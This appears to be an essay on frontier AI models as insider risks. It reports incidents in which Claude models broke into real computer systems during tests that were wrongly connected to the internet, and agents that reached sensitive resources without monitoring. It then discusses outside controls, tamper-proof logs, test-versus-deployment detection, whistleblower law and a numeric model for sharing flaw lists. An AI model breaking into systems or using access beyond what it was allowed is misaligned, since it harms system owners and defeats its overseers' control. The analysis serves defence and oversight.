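Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. It found them only later, when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Zvi takes this as a reason to doubt that the company would notice worse behaviour. Anthropic's August report also disclosed that the company had let some unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources without monitoring. The office of Rep. Casar, a member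 of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, proposes that companies treat every advanced model as a possible insider risk. This doesn't require believing that the model is malicious, since any capable insider can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Nadella wants companies to:

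- put the controls on what a model can reach and do outside the model
- keep readable, tamper-proof records of every meaningful action
- avoid letting any model be the only check on its own work
- make sure that an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task.

Microsoft sells security software as well as AI, so it would gain if companies followed this advice. The advice is still sound because it doesn't depend on making models trustworthy, which is much harder. It works less well when an agent's permitted actions are themselves dangerous. For example, an agent that repairs flaws for a bank needs details of those flaws, and an outside control cannot easily distinguish a useful message about a flaw from a leak.

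Ten thousand copies of one AI model may all react to the same situation in the same way, so they are closer to one insider than to 10,000 separate ones. This is a good reason to have a different model, or a person, check their work. But a company can test a model with the same temptation thousands of times before giving it any access, which it can't do with an employee. The results are reassuring only if the model can't distinguish the test from real use.

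### When the insider may be right

An employee who copies the results of a hidden safety test to give to a regulator may be using their access for its intended purpose, but the log would record the same download if they were stealing the results.

Safeguards against leaks can also make cover-ups easier. When knowledge is divided, fewer people can see that something is wrong. Intensive monitoring lets managers see who has read embarrassing files. Contracts can also silence people. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms.

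California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. It also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

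The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and a company can take a serious risk without breaking any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed wider national protection.

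European staff have somewhat broader rights. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors as well as employees, and allow someone to go public if official reports get no proper response or the danger is imminent.

A regulator can usually act on a description, a test result or the name of a file to request, without receiving the exploit or the model weights. Companies can make this easier by naming, in advance, an outsider cleared to see the secret. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, goes further and calls for independent examiners inside AI companies, like the officials the Pentagon stations in weapons factories. An employee could then show an examiner the evidence without taking it out of the building. The examiners would also be insiders, so they would need the same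 limits on copying as everyone else.

### Admitting 1,000 people or 10,000

Suppose a company has a model that finds serious flaws, and expects a six-month head start. Repairs become available after three months with 1,000 defenders, or two months with 10,000. Users take four months on average to install them. By the earlier formula for protected users, 53% are protected before the head start ends with 1,000 defenders, and 63% with 10,000. If attacks would cost $10 billion with nobody protected, the larger group reduces the damage from $4.7 billion to $3.7 billion.

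Now suppose that one insider in 10,000 defects each year, and that everyone admitted can see the full list of flaws. Over six months, the chance of at least one defection is 4.9% with 1,000 people and 39% with 10,000. If a leak would cost another $4 billion by exposing people who would otherwise have updated in time, the risk of a leak adds $0.2 billion to the expected damage with 1,000 people and $1.6 billion with 10,000. That brings the totals to $4.9 billion and $5.3 billion, so the company should admit 1,000. If a leak would cost less than about $3 billion, it should admit 10,000.

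But the company can also admit 10,000 people and show the full list to only 100 of them. The other 9,900 see only the flaws in their own software, and a defector among them does $100 million of damage. Suppose the extra coordination delays repairs by a week, to two and a quarter months. The table gives the expected damage in billions of dollars.

| Yearly chance that an insider defects | 1,000 people, all see the full list | 10,000 people, all see the full list | 10,000 people, 100 see the full list |
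| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1.3 million | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Dividing the list is the best choice unless defection is extremely rare, and even then it costs only $0.2 billion more than showing everyone the whole list. Since nobody knows the defection rate, a cautious company should divide the list.

The result depends on the extra 9,000 people speeding up repairs. If they only send more reports to the same overworked maintainers, the company should keep the smaller group and spend the money on maintainers instead.

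The benefit of dividing the list also depends on the 100 people who see all of it, since recruiters will concentrate on them. If each had a 1% chance a year of changing sides, the expected damage with a divided list would rise from $4.0 billion to $5.5 billion, more than if the company had admitted 1,000 people and shown them all the full list. The company should therefore apply its strictest safeguards to these 100, including second approvals and logs they can't alter, even though they will mostly be its most senior and trusted people.
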